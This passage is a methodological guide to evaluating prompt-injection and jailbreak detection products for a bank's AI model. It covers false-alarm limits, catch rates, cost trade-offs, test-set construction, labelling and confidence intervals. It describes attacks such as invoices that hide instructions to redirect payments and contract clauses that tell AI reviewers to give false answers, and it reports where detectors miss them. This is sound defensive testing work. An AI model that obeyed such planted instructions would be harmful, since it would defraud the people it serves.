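To compare products fairly, the buyer sets each one to the highest false-alarm rate they can accept. That limit can be based on how many false alarms the business can handle. If the bank's assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and its staff can review 20 alerts a day, the limit is about 0.2%.

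Products need to meet the false-alarm limit on the buyer's own traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested research detectors against twelve families of jailbreaks, with each threshold set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was protecting. On a different collection of real prompts, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The paper used only 200 prompts to set each threshold, so chance alone could have raised a rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher.

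When the researchers set the thresholds on real users' prompts, false alarms came back under control, but the detectors caught few attacks. On one model, MTK was very good at ranking attacks above harmless prompts (AUC 0.962), but its average catch rate was 74.2% when the researchers aimed for 5% false alarms and 17.4% when they aimed for 1%. At the 1% setting, none of the four detectors that read a model's internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, on any model.

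Averages can also hide gaps between types of attack. At the 5% setting, the same detector caught more than 90% of the attacks in four families but only 0.2% in another. The bank should therefore report separate catch rates for jailbreaks, injected invoices and any other attack it fears. It should also check settings slightly above and below its limit, because the catch rate can change sharply between them. On another model, MTK's catch rate for one family went from 11.4% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

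### Tasks, delays and reviewers

A false-alarm rate per message understates the disruption when an agent's task involves many checks. If an agent reads ten tool outputs and the detector flags 1% of harmless outputs, about 10% of tasks will hit at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 30% of harmless outputs, enough to interrupt 60% of the tasks. Buyers of agent tools should therefore count completed tasks with and without the product.

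One experiment in *CT0* (2026) does this with 32 AgentDojo tasks and two attacks on each. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when not under attack, and the attacker succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. One guard cut the attacker's successes to four but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another cut successes to two, and the agent still completed 22 tasks. On attack success alone, the two guards look about equally good. A simple pattern-matching guard stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attempts, compared with 42 without a guard.

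Some guardrails also add considerable running costs. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that use a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's action before allowing it. On office-style digital tasks, the strictest version improved adherence to safety rules for all four agents tested, but three completed less of their work. On simulated household tasks, three of the four agents had a lower rate of confirmed safe successes with the guardrail than without it. The number of tokens used (the chunks of text that model providers bill for) rose about sixfold on the digital tasks and threefold on the household ones.

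A buyer should measure both the median delay and the delay for the slowest 5% of requests. Goehausen and Sousa report a median delay of 53 milliseconds for their detector, but 5% of requests took 571 milliseconds or longer, because about one request in ten goes through a second stage of analysis. An agent whose task needs ten checks would have about a 65% chance of triggering that slower stage at least once. The reported delays come from servers that were already warmed up and not overloaded, so the buyer should measure at its own busy times. Some products are too slow even on average. In Palit and Woods's test, Rebuff took 29 seconds per prompt, while Lakera Guard took 0.07 seconds.

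Review load is the number of alerts multiplied by the time each one takes to review. At 10,000 messages a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, the bank would get about 100 false alerts daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than eight hours a day, which is a full-time job. The buyer should time reviewers during the test, because a product that explains its alerts clearly may take less time to review than one that raises slightly fewer of them.

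### Choosing a threshold by cost

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* sets out the dilemma for anyone who receives alerts. As that paper explains, acting on every alert is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alerts makes the system useless. A buyer can look for a sensible middle by putting a rough price on each kind of mistake:

expected cost = N × [p × (1 − c) × L + (1 − p) × f × A]

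Here N is the number of messages, p is the base rate, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. L is the average loss from a missed attack, and A is the average cost of a false alarm, including staff time and the customer's lost work.

Suppose the bank expects a million messages with 100 attacks among them, and estimates L at $5,000 and A at $4. It could compare the two settings that Goehausen and Sousa published for their detector:

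| Setting | Missed attacks | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No product | 100 | 0 | $500,000 |
| 95.4% catch rate, 1.0% false alarms | 4.6 | 9,999 | about $63,000 |
| 98.9% catch rate, 4.2% false alarms | 1.1 | 41,996 | about $173,000 |

The setting with fewer false alarms wins easily. The other one catches 3.5 more attacks at the price of about 32,000 more false alarms, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost over 9,100 times as much as a false alarm, or about $37,000 here. (The catch rates come from public benchmarks and would probably be lower on the bank's traffic.)

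L is usually the hardest number to estimate, since one stolen payment can cost far more than the average. The bank could repeat the calculation with a low and a high estimate of L. If the same setting comes out best both times, the bank doesn't need a precise figure.

L should also allow for attacks that would fail anyway. If the bank's model resists 90% of attacks on its own, the average loss from an attack that reaches it falls from $5,000 to $500. The cheaper setting then saves about $8,000 per million messages, before the licence fee, instead of $437,000. This assumes the model also resists 90% of the attacks the filter misses. If the filter and the model tend to miss the same attacks, the saving is even smaller.

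### What the product adds to the model

The value of a product therefore depends on what would have happened without it, and a tester can easily credit the product with something the model did. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a June draft from an association that includes security vendors and testing labs, separates six outcomes. The table applies them to an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different account.

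| Outcome | What happens at the bank | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product blocks the payment, or removes the instruction before the model reads it | Credit to the product |
| Detected but not prevented | The product raises an alert, but the payment goes through | A detection, counted separately |
| Model refusal | The model declines to follow the instruction, and the product had no part in it | No credit to the product |
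| Model recognition | The model remarks that the invoice looks suspicious, but nothing stops the payment | No credit to the product |
| Missed | The payment goes through and the product does nothing | A miss |
| Inconclusive | The logs don't show what happened, or they conflict | Neither a success nor a miss |

A product can earn credit at any stage, so blocking the payment counts even if the product overlooked the invoice. An alert that arrives after the money has gone doesn't count as prevention. The draft also recommends favoring evidence the tester can observe, such as whether the payment call reached its destination, over the vendor's account of events.

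Suppose the bank tests 100 such invoices. Without the product, the model refuses 80 and pays the thief on the other 20. With the product switched on, the thief gets paid on only 8, so the product prevented 12 of the 20 thefts, or 60%. The vendor correctly reports that the system stopped 92% of attacks, but a product that did nothing would have scored 80%. Counting the product's own blocks can also overstate its effect. If it blocked 30 invoices, the model might have refused 18 of them anyway.

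AMTSO gets that figure by counting an attack as a valid test case only if it can succeed with the product absent or disabled. The bank would first run all 100 invoices without the product, then score the product on the 20 whose attacks succeeded. The draft also recommends repeating runs where the model's behaviour varies, and testing again without the product afterwards in case a model update has changed which attacks work.

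The other 18 blocks may be worth reporting too, because they could start to matter if the bank later switches to a cheaper model that refuses fewer attacks. The bank could give the product's catch rate on all 100 invoices as a secondary figure, as long as it doesn't present that rate as harm prevented.

Published research can also confuse the guardrail's refusals with the model's. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how many of a protected system's refusals came from each. The guardrail's share was 0% in one setting, 41–45% in another and 99% in a third, but all three would have looked the same in a normal results table. The guardrail replaced the model's reply with a fixed message, so the researchers could count its blocks by searching for that message, without collecting new data. A buyer can do the same with saved replies, but still needs the run without the guardrail to find out what the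 model would have refused by itself.

Comparing products with an unprotected system can also reveal which ones add almost no protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one kind of attack succeeded 74% of the time against a model with no safeguards. A separate guard model cut this to 3%, but five of the six other safeguards made no detectable difference. Inconclusive results also need their own category. In the same study, the AI model that graded the replies sometimes refused to do so, and counting those refusals as safe replies would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

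A filter may replace a good response with a worse one. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that filters in front of medical assistants sometimes blocked a question with a standard refusal before the model could give a more helpful refusal.

As models get better at resisting attacks, a filter has less harm left to prevent, but its false alarms are just as disruptive. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that builds on AgentDojo, tested a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with and without the filter PIGuard. Static attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the unprotected model. PIGuard cut that to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. At these rates, if one task in 10,000 contained an attack, the bank would lose more than 35,000 ordinary tasks for every successful attack it prevented.

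## How should test cases be collected and labelled?

A product's catch rate on a set of test cases only helps a buyer if those cases resemble what the product will face in use. Unrepresentative cases have misled medical researchers too. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One reason, now called spectrum bias, was that studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Almost any test looks good if it only has to distinguish gravely ill patients from people in perfect health.

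A filter's measured catch rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. Suppose a filter catches 95% of blunt attacks and 40% of disguised ones. Its overall catch rate is 84% if 80% of the attacks are blunt, but 51% if only 20% are. The base rate, meaning the share of all test cases that are attacks, doesn't affect either figure. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* makes the same point about the mix of patients, and uses the word "effect" rather than "bias" because performance really differs between groups.

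### Harmless cases from the buyer's own traffic

The best harmless cases are real ones that the buyer draws at random. If staff pick messages that seem typical, they will probably skip the odd ones that cause false alarms. But a simple random draw may include very few cases from small but important parts of the traffic. The usual solution is to divide the traffic into strata, such as language, task and type of tool output, and draw at random within each. Suppose the bank does this and gets the following results for one filter:

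| Stratum | Share of traffic | Cases drawn | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat in English | 80% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Chat in other languages | 5% | 500 | 15 | 3.0% |
| Invoices and attachments | 5% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Tool outputs | 10% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

The filter flagged 32 of 2,500 cases, or 1.3%, but that overstates the disruption because the bank drew extra cases from the small strata. Weighting each stratum's rate by that stratum's share of traffic gives 0.5%. The table also shows that customers who don't write in English get 15 times as many false alarms, which the overall rate would hide.

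The bank should sample traffic as it arrives, before any existing filter removes messages. Otherwise the sample will lack the messages that are hardest for filters to classify. It should cover several weeks, since invoices may bunch at the end of the month. The bank should keep routine messages in proportion to how often they occur, because a tool that wrongly flags a standard password confirmation would do so thousands of times. A company that hasn't launched its assistant yet can start with customer emails, call-centre chats or a staff pilot, and replace them with real traffic later.

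### Harmless cases that resemble attacks

A random sample may contain few messages that look like attacks but aren't, so the buyer should collect extra ones. For the bank, these could include questions about fraud, a supplier's genuine notice of new account details and a security newsletter that a customer wants summarised. AMTSO's June draft suggests including legitimate work that looks risky, such as an authorised bulk export of data to an approved destination. It says testers should keep false alarms out of the aggregate attack scores and, where useful, break them down by type of work.

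The buyer should report results for these look-alikes separately, because it chose them for their difficulty. If it mixed them into the random sample, the false-alarm rate would depend mostly on how many it added.

The source of the look-alikes also matters. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections and wrote another 600 themselves. Retraining their detectors on extra look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but a substantial share of the false alarms on the public prompts remained, and adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. A buyer that tested only on prompts it had written could conclude that a vendor had fixed a problem that its customers would still run into. Real messages should make up as much of this set as possible.

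### Personal data and synthetic cases

Customers' messages contain names, account numbers and sometimes family or medical details, so sending them to several vendors creates a new risk. AMTSO's draft says test environments should use only synthetic or approved data, and rules out real customer records, credentials, payment instruments and live accounts. This is practical when testing the whole assistant, because the bank can invent customers, invoices and balances.

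Measuring false alarms is harder because it requires real messages, which can contain personal details. If a product can run inside the bank's systems, the bank's privacy staff may approve using real messages there. Otherwise the bank can replace personal details with invented ones in the same format. An invented account number is better than a blank or a tag saying "removed", which would never appear in normal use.

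Having an AI model rewrite every message hides more, but it also changes the style. Shire and Kim used a model to paraphrase all their ordinary harmless prompts, and they caution that the resulting false-alarm rates describe the paraphrased text rather than the originals. The bank could check how much this matters by running a product on both versions of a small approved sample and counting how many verdicts change.

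### Where to find attacks

Real attacks are usually too rare to collect by random sampling, so the buyer has to assemble them from several sources.

| Source | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacks that would do the most damage, including ones that haven't happened yet | Limited by what the buyer can imagine |
| Incidents | The methods and wording of real attackers | Mostly attacks that someone noticed |
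| Public collections | Many cases at little cost | Vendors may have trained on them |
| Newly written cases | Attacks no vendor has seen | Reflects the writer's habits |

A threat model is a written account of who might attack the system, what they want and how they could reach it. AMTSO's draft classifies cases by the attacker's route in, the target, the type of harm, its severity, the environment and the capabilities the attack needs. The bank could list routes on one side of a grid and harms on the other, then look for important combinations with no cases, such as invoices that redirect a payment.

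Using past incidents as test cases can give the current supplier an unfair advantage. Its filter may have found most of them, and it would catch nearly 100% of the attacks it had already flagged. The bank should record how each attack was found and report results separately for those that customers, staff or auditors found.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, recommends public benchmarks only where they are well designed and represent the buyer's context. It lists BIPIA and other collections of injection attacks as references for techniques and goals that testers can adapt. It offers no public benchmark for data leaks, because leaks depend on what data the system can reach.

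People who write new attacks should work without seeing the existing attacks, or they will tend to produce variations of them. The buyer should also put all versions of an attack in the same set, either development or holdout. Shire and Kim did this with paraphrases so that a detector couldn't be trained on one version and tested on another.

The record for each case should include its source, author, date and any parent case. This lets the buyer check whether cases from one source are skewing the result. For example, if Vendor A supplies 30 of 100 attacks and its product catches all 30 but only half of the other 70, the product scores 65% and beats a rival that catches 60% from every source. AMTSO warns against giving too much weight to cases from any single vendor.

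### Does the attack work without the product?

AMTSO's draft guidelines normally count an attack only if it works with the product switched off. AMTSO adopted and published the guidelines on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page.

An attack can stop working for reasons unrelated to the product. For example, the server meant to receive stolen data may be down, or a tool may no longer connect. Under the draft, testers may simulate the attacker's server if they can still confirm the harmful result. Such failures, like model updates, are a reason to check each attack before and after the test. Under the draft, testers should also report any change. Harmless tasks also need a baseline run without the product, so that the product isn't blamed for tasks that fail anyway.

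One successful run beforehand isn't enough if the model's behaviour varies. Suppose the bank finds 20 invoices that fooled its assistant once, but each works only half the time. A product that does nothing would appear to prevent about ten of the 20 thefts. The bank can avoid this error by running each invoice several times with and without the product and comparing how often the theft succeeds.

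The score can also change if the bank checks again after the test whether the attacks work without the product. In the earlier example, the product prevented 12 of 20 thefts, or 60%. If three of those 12 attacks no longer work without the product, a model update may have stopped them instead. Leaving them out gives nine of 17, or 53%.

Even if the bank tests only the filter, it can first try the attacks on its assistant and use the ones that work as the main test set.

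### Attacks and harmless controls in legal contracts

A test set that combines collected attacks with a separate set of harmless messages resembles a medical case-control study, which compares known patients with a separate healthy group. This design tends to overstate a test's accuracy. One measure of accuracy is the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. Across 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, this ratio was three times as high in studies with this design as in studies of ordinary clinic patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Inflation of that size would make a filter that catches 84% of attacks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless messages appear to catch 90% and wrongly flag 10%.

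*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a later analysis, put the figure at 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Buyers can rarely avoid this design, but they can make the two groups more alike by placing attacks in the same kinds of documents as the harmless cases. They can also insert harmless text the same way they insert attacks, to see whether a product reacts to the attack or just to the edit. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, did both for legal contracts. All three work at Ivo AI, which drew part of the test set from a contract-review service in use. The other party to a deal writes much of the text such a service processes, and may want to influence the review.

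The researchers ran eleven freely available detectors on 683 private and 510 public contracts, all unmodified, to measure false alarms. They then inserted 14 short passages, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection. Nine passages contained instructions for an AI reviewer to give a false answer, leave something out or rely on the wrong text. Three contained no instructions, only claims that the matter was already settled or out of scope. The two harmless controls were an ordinary clause about sending notices and a request for AI reviewers to include the contract's effective date.

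The researchers compared each modified contract with its original because a detector's score often depended more on the contract than on the insertion. For one detector, the choice of contract explained about 97% of the variation in scores.

| Detector | Private contracts flagged | Public contracts flagged | Score rose after an attack | Score rose after harmless text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100.0% | 68% | 35% |
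| deepset | 91.4% | 100.0% | 83% | 72% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 37% | 36% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 90% | 83% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 64% |

*Selected results from Heimann and colleagues. The last two columns cover the private contracts and the nine instruction attacks, with ties counted as half, so 50% means the insertion made no overall difference.*

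Horizon Labs' score rose 90% of the time after attacks and 83% of the time after harmless text, which suggests that it was mostly reacting to the edit. Without the harmless controls, it would have looked like a good detector of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 (22M) had no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. The researchers also wrote five simple text patterns before the test, and no detector beat the patterns on both catch rate and false alarms.

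Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model that the researchers instructed to look for manipulation, did far better. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged only 1.7% of the unmodified private contracts but flagged the harmless request to AI reviewers 80% of the time. A test on ordinary contracts alone would have missed that weakness. When Opus rechecked everything Haiku flagged, the false alarm rate on the harmless request fell to zero. Together, the two models caught 90% of the instruction attacks at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

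Heimann and colleagues also found that ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest attacks when it read them alone, but caught the same attacks only 2% of the time inside a contract, so test sets should place attacks in complete documents. When they changed the subject of the attacks from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's figure rose from 37% to 77%, so a test that covers one subject may not predict performance on another. The detectors in the study read contracts in pieces, and one flagged piece was enough to flag the whole contract, so false alarms become more likely as documents get longer, just as they do when an agent runs more checks.

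The study covers only English-language US commercial contracts and uses planted attacks because few real ones are known. It also scores detectors without checking whether the attacks would have fooled a contract reviewer, so it doesn't meet AMTSO's standard for a valid test case.

### Writing and checking the labels

Labelling should start with a written policy that defines an attack and gives borderline examples. The three passages in the contract study that only made claims are hard to label. A clause saying that certain terms are in a separate letter could be manipulation, but it could also be true. The bank has the same difficulty with an invoice that gives new account details. Labellers may not be able to decide from the text alone, so the policy should specify what else they may consult, such as the supplier's records, and what they should do if they still can't tell.

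Two people should then label each case independently, without seeing any product's output, to avoid the expectation bias described earlier. In the 218 medical evaluations, the diagnostic odds ratio was 1.3 times as high when the people deciding the true diagnosis knew the test result, although the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 1.9. A third person, also blind to the outputs, can settle disagreements.

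Planted cases need checking too, because their author's idea of a harmless sentence may differ from other people's. Heimann and colleagues asked one AI model to write new pairs of attacks and harmless instructions, and a model from a different company to label them without seeing the intended answers. The labels matched the intended answers on 91.7% of the items, and leaving out the disputed items didn't change the conclusions. An AI labeller may be a cheap second opinion, but it should not come from the same family as a model inside one of the products, since the two could make the same mistakes.

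The buyer should report how often the labellers agreed. Simple percentages can mislead when nearly all cases are harmless, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shire and Kim had two people label 200 of their look-alikes. The labellers agreed on 199, but kappa was only 0.85 because nearly all the cases were harmless, which put chance agreement at about 97%. One more disagreement would have cut kappa to 0.75 or lower. The buyer should publish the counts alongside kappa and include plenty of both attacks and harmless cases in the sample. Agreement on the type of attack can be lower. When two people sorted 150 attacks into six types, they agreed on 81%, for a kappa of 0.76.

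Cases that remain in dispute after a third opinion should go into a separate class. A few such cases can change a low false-alarm rate considerably. Suppose a filter flags four of 2,000 clearly harmless messages and eight of ten disputed ones. Its false-alarm rate is 0.2% without the disputed messages and 0.6% if they all count as harmless. The buyer should report both figures. The disputed class should stay fixed once products have run, because otherwise someone could reclassify an awkward miss as disputed.

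### A sepsis model with a misleading label

A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how much the choice of label can matter. Epic Systems, a vendor of hospital records software, sold the model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. The data included 2,552 cases of sepsis.

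Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the sepsis patients (1,709), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients (6,971). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed two labelling choices, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

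The bank would make a similar mistake if it labelled a message as an attack only when its staff had acted on it. A product that copied the staff's judgement would score well, and an attack that both missed would be counted as harmless. The label should depend on what the message was meant to do.

Epic later released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems. At three of the four, the results matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Better labels may have helped. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the new version on an established clinical definition of sepsis. The follow-up study used the same definition.

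Even so, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four systems, and the share of alerts that were real ranged from 13% to 26%. The researchers recommend that each institution validate the model locally.

The follow-up also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advised against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the catch rate there from 60% to 42%. A buyer must likewise decide whether to exclude a test case or count it as missed when a product can't open a file or times out. If the attack would still reach the assistant, it should count as a miss.

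### Attacks that nobody checks

Measuring a catch rate on live traffic can also introduce a very large bias, because reviewers usually check what a product flagged and seldom check what it let through. *Assessment of Radiologic Tests* (Begg and McNeil, 1988) describes this kind of bias, caused by incomplete verification, in studies of medical scans.

Suppose live traffic contains 1,000 attacks and a tool flags 600 of them. Reviewers check every flag and confirm all 600. They also check a random 5% of the messages the tool passed and find 20 of the 400 attacks it missed. The company reports a catch rate of 97%, because the tool caught 600 of the 620 known attacks, but the true rate is 60%.

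The correction is simple if the company recorded how it sampled. Each attack found in the 5% sample stands for 20, so the 20 attacks represent 400 misses and the estimated catch rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. This estimate is fairly rough, because the reviewers might easily have found 12 attacks or 28 by chance, which would have given catch rates of 71% or 52%.

Checking 5% may also be impractical. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, ten million messages would contain about 1,000 attacks, and reviewers would have to read about 500,000 messages that the tool passed. The company could check more of the messages that scored just below the threshold and fewer of the rest, then weight each result to account for its chance of selection. Planted attacks avoid most of this problem because the buyer already knows where they are.

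If buyers run several products on the same traffic and reviewers check every message that any product flagged, the reviewers can see which product caught more of the known attacks. They can't see the attacks that every product missed, so all the catch rates will be too high.

Reviewers should also use the same standard for messages the tool flagged and messages it passed. In the 218 medical evaluations, studies that used different methods to confirm positive and negative results had a diagnostic odds ratio 2.2 times as high as studies that used one method for both. A company could similarly overstate a tool's accuracy if it fully investigated every alert but only skimmed the messages the tool had passed.

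### Checking a study with QUADAS-2

Medical reviewers use a checklist called QUADAS-2 to look for these problems in published studies. NICE's *Tools and resources*, from the body that advises England's health service on treatments, reproduces the form. It covers four areas, and asks both whether a study is likely to be biased and whether it applies to the reader's own question. A buyer can adapt it to vendors' reports, published research or its own plans. Here it is applied to the contract study:

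| QUADAS-2 area | Question for a product test | The contract study |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the testers take a random or consecutive sample of cases? | They used every contract in both collections to measure false alarms, but they planted the attacks |
| Index test (the product) | Did they fix the threshold before seeing the results? | They used the vendors' default for the contracts flagged |
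| Reference standard (the labels) | Are the labels likely to be right, and did labellers work without seeing the product's output? | The labels came from what the researchers had inserted, and they assumed that unmodified contracts were harmless |
| Flow and timing | Did every case get a label by the same method, and did all of them count in the results? | They didn't check the unmodified contracts for real attacks |

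That last gap hardly matters for a detector that flags 92% of contracts, since nobody would expect most of them to contain attacks. It could matter for one that flags 0.3%, because a single real attack among the 683 private contracts could account for one of its two flags. A bigger concern for the bank would be whether the study applies to its invoices, which are much shorter than contracts and contain different language. It would need to repeat the test with its own invoices.

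## How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a product catches all 20 attacks in a demonstration, and the buyer drew those attacks fairly from the ones it expects to face. The product could still miss about one attack in six. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 83% to 100%. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over repeated tests, it would contain the true rate 95% of the time.) The interval starts at 83.2% because a product with that catch rate would have a 2.5% chance of catching all 20 attacks. A product with a true catch rate of 90% would get a perfect score 12% of the time.

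### The rule of three

The same reasoning shows how many harmless cases a buyer needs. If a filter's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n harmless messages is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so f is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula, f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small trials of new treatments. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial.

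To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a buyer needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, since 3/n is then 0.001. The bank's limit of 0.2% would take about 1,500. These figures use one-sided limits because the buyer only wants to know whether the rate is too high. With a two-sided interval, like the one for the demonstration, 0.1% would take about 3,700 messages.

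Most good products will raise at least one false alarm, though. A filter with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without one. One false alarm raises the number of messages needed to about 4,750, and two raise it to about 6,300. To give that filter roughly an 80% chance of passing, the buyer would have to plan to test about 20,000 messages and allow up to 12 false alarms.

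### Intervals for a catch rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged people who test language models to report their uncertainty, and recommended the textbook formula:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. The formula works well on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but for a tool that catches 20 cases out of 20, it gives a range from 100% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 20,000 test sets at each of several sizes to check how often these intervals contained the true rate. The textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases, and less often with smaller sets.

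They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, works differently. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a score this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which a score this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. For a product that catches 80% of the attacks in a test, the two methods give:

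| Attacks | Caught | Wilson interval | Width (points) | Exact interval | Width (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40 | 67.0–88.8% | 21.8 | 66.3–90.0% | 23.7 |
| 200 | 160 | 73.9–85.0% | 11.0 | 73.8–85.3% | 11.5 |
| 400 | 320 | 75.8–83.6% | 7.8 | 75.7–83.8% | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77.4–82.4% | 5.0 | 77.4–82.4% | 5.1 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many attacks. The number of cases matters much more than the choice of method, as long as the buyer avoids the textbook formula on small sets. If the bank divides 400 attacks equally among eight types, it has only 50 of each, so the first row applies to each type's catch rate.

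Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran new simulations for tests with fewer than 100 cases and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results and measures how much the score varies. When a tool scores perfectly, the bootstrap fails just as the textbook formula does, because every new sample is perfect too. Young used bootstrap intervals, as did Goehausen and Sousa, but this probably made little difference to their headline results, which came from 1,445 and 12,111 cases. Young gives a margin of 8.2 points either way for the 145 new prompts, so chance alone can't explain Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall on them.

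Low false-alarm rates are especially uncertain relative to their size. In the bank's sample of its own traffic, the filter flagged two of 1,000 English chat messages, or 0.2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.05% to 0.73%. If the assistant handles 8,000 such messages a day, there could be between 4 and 58 false alarms daily.

### Setting a pass mark

Suppose the bank will only consider products that catch at least 80% of attacks. If it passes every product that scores 80% on 50 attacks, one with a true catch rate of 75% will get through about a quarter of the time. A stricter rule is to require the lower limit of the interval to be above 80%. But then a good product may fail because the test was too small, so the bank should choose the number of attacks with that in mind:

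n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

In this formula, p₀ is the pass mark and p₁ is the true catch rate of a product the bank would not want to reject. The 1.645 limits a product at the pass mark to a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives the better product an 80% chance. If the better product catches 90% of attacks, the bank needs about 83 attacks. If it catches 85%, the bank needs about 370, and if it catches 82%, about 2,400. So it makes little sense to set the pass mark just below the catch rate the bank expects.

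Pass marks need another adjustment when an AI model does the grading. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test of whether a failure rate is below a set tolerance when the AI judge makes mistakes. Suppose the bank will accept a system in which 10% of attacks succeed, and its judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks but also labels 5% of failed ones as successful. At a true rate of 10%, the judge would label 13.5% of attacks as successful (0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%), so the bank should compare the judge's figure with 13.5%, not 10%. The bank also has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which it would estimate from a sample that people have labelled.

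This correction is needed even when the judge and human graders agree closely. Arawjo found that with yes-or-no grades, closer agreement reduced the risk of false findings but didn't eliminate it. With ratings on a scale, the risk was often greatest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample and using it to correct the judge's results.

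### Comparing two products on the same attacks

Suppose the bank runs two products on the same 400 attacks. Product A catches 340, or 85%, and Product B catches 320, or 80%.

| | B caught it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A caught it | 295 | 45 | 340 |
| A missed it | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

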